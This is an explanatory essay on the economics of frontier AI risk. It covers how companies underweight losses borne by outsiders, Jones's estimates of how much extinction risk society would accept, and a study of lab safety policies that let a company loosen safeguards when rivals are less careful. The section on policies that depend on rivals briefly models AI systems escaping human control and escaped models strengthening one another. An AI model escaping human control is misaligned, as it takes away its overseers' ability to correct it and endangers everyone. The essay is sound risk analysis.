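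Suppose failure would cost the shareholders $10bn and would cost customers and workers another $6bn. Without prevention, the chance of failure is 20%, and each $1bn of spending cuts whatever chance remains by 63%. Spending more is worthwhile until the remaining chance multiplied by the loss falls to $1bn. If the company counts only the shareholders' loss, it spends $0.69bn and leaves a 10% chance of failure. If it counted the full $16bn loss, it would spend $1.16bn and leave a 6.25% chance.

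The underspending doesn't depend on limited liability or a taste for gambling. In an earlier version, *A Critique of Shareholder Value Maximization* (2013), Magill and colleagues assume risk-neutral shareholders, competitive markets and no pollution, and find that the company still spends too little. More risk-averse shareholders might spend more on preventing rare disasters, but they still wouldn't count the other $6bn.

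Magill and colleagues propose that a company should maximise the combined gains of its shareholders, customers and workers. It could measure those gains by issuing tradable rights to buy from it or work for it, and looking at their prices. They take seriously the economist Jean Tirole's objection that managers who answer to everybody can justify almost any decision by pointing to somebody who benefits. They therefore limit the scheme to people close to the company whose gains can be measured. They think regulation, taxes or subsidies would work better for harm to people spread across the whole economy.

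For ordinary failures, frontier AI companies may not be very large in this sense, since many of their customers could switch to a rival. A catastrophe would mostly harm people who are neither customers nor employees, so it belongs with the harms that Magill and colleagues leave to governments. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors are supposed to weigh those people's interests anyway, but they have no market price to check their judgment against.

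### How much danger would society accept?

A society that bears the whole danger might still accept some of it to become richer. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, calculated how much danger it would accept in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest example, AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% each year but carries a 1% annual chance of human extinction. Society can stop using AI at any time and keep the gains.

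Jones describes the utility of consuming c as

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ),

or ū + log c when γ is 1. Extinction has a utility of zero. The higher γ is, the faster the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Jones sets ū so that a year of life today is worth about six times what a person consumes in a year, in line with what Americans give up to avoid a risk of death.

Society should continue as long as another year's growth is worth more than the added danger. At 10% growth and 1% danger, it should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. That ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to live for and less need of another dollar. How quickly it rises depends on γ:

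| γ | When society stops | Consumption by then | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | after 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | after 4.5 years | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | after 2.4 years | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same benefit, so society keeps accepting the risk for decades, and unlimited consumption would justify any chance of extinction short of certainty. With γ at 2 or 3, people soon have most of the benefit that consumption can provide, so even unlimited consumption would justify at most a 14% or 8% chance of extinction, respectively.

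The results also depend heavily on the assumed danger. If the yearly chance of extinction were 2% instead of 1%, society should not start at any of these values of γ. But Jones finds that people would accept much more danger if AI also helped them live longer, because they would then be weighing lives against lives.

Curvature matters much less for smaller gains. If AI offered a single 50% rise in consumption, Jones's utility functions imply that society would accept up to a 6.3% chance of extinction if γ is 1, 5.3% if it is 2 and 4.4% if it is 3. Even if γ were zero, meaning people were risk-neutral about consumption, they would accept at most 7.7%.

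A risk-neutral company that could raise its own value by 50% would accept up to a 33% chance of catastrophe. People would accept less, mostly because they count the loss of their lives, which they value at several times what they consume, while the company counts only its market value. Making the company more risk-averse about money would narrow the gap, but the company would still leave people's lives out of its calculation. Competition can widen the gap, as in Gan's baseline race, where the labs accept a 75% chance of catastrophe.

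### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Some companies also measure danger by how much they add to the danger their rivals have already created. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI, examined the published safety policies of frontier developers. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had such policies, and at least six of them referred to this kind of comparison, though Microsoft's and Amazon's did so only loosely.

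Several of these clauses were recent:

- Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with government. From October 2024, it could consider weaker safeguards if another developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.
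- OpenAI added a clause in April 2025. It could adjust its safeguards only after confirming that a rival had released a dangerous system without comparable ones. It would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival.
- Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of safety protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September but still allowed for weaker security if comparable public models had weaker security.
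- Meta's 2025 policy applied its critical threshold only if a catastrophe would not happen without "this particular model".

The reasoning resembles Tan's model, in which a state deploys dangerous AI because its rival would otherwise deploy it, with the same chance of disaster. This reasoning holds if the danger is the same whether one company or two take the risk. For example, a terrorist who can already get help from one model may gain little from a second.

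It works badly for accidents. If two companies each have a model with an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one model escapes is 1.99%. The second company adds 0.99 percentage points, almost as much as the first. Williams and colleagues point out that escaped models might also make each other more dangerous. For everyday harms such as bad medical advice, the total grows with the number of people who use an unsafe model.

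A company must also know that its rival is as capable and less careful. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably tell, because rivals keep some safeguards secret and developers struggle to measure even their own models' abilities. A mistake in either judgment leads to weaker protection. Competitive pressure makes these mistakes more likely, and a company that needs revenue soon has the most to gain from concluding that its rival is careless.

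Small increases in risk can also add up. If six companies each decide that an extra half a percentage point is negligible, together they add about 3 points. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival limits how far it can weaken its safeguards, but if every company followed the same rule, they could all end up only slightly more careful than the least careful one.

A company that weakens its safeguards may face legal costs. Williams and colleagues note that it would struggle to call a danger unforeseeable after writing a policy about it. In some jurisdictions, it could not escape liability by arguing that its rivals would have caused the harm anyway. They draw an analogy to a worker who develops cancer after working at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Precautions at only one mine would not have saved him, but some courts would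 hold all five liable.
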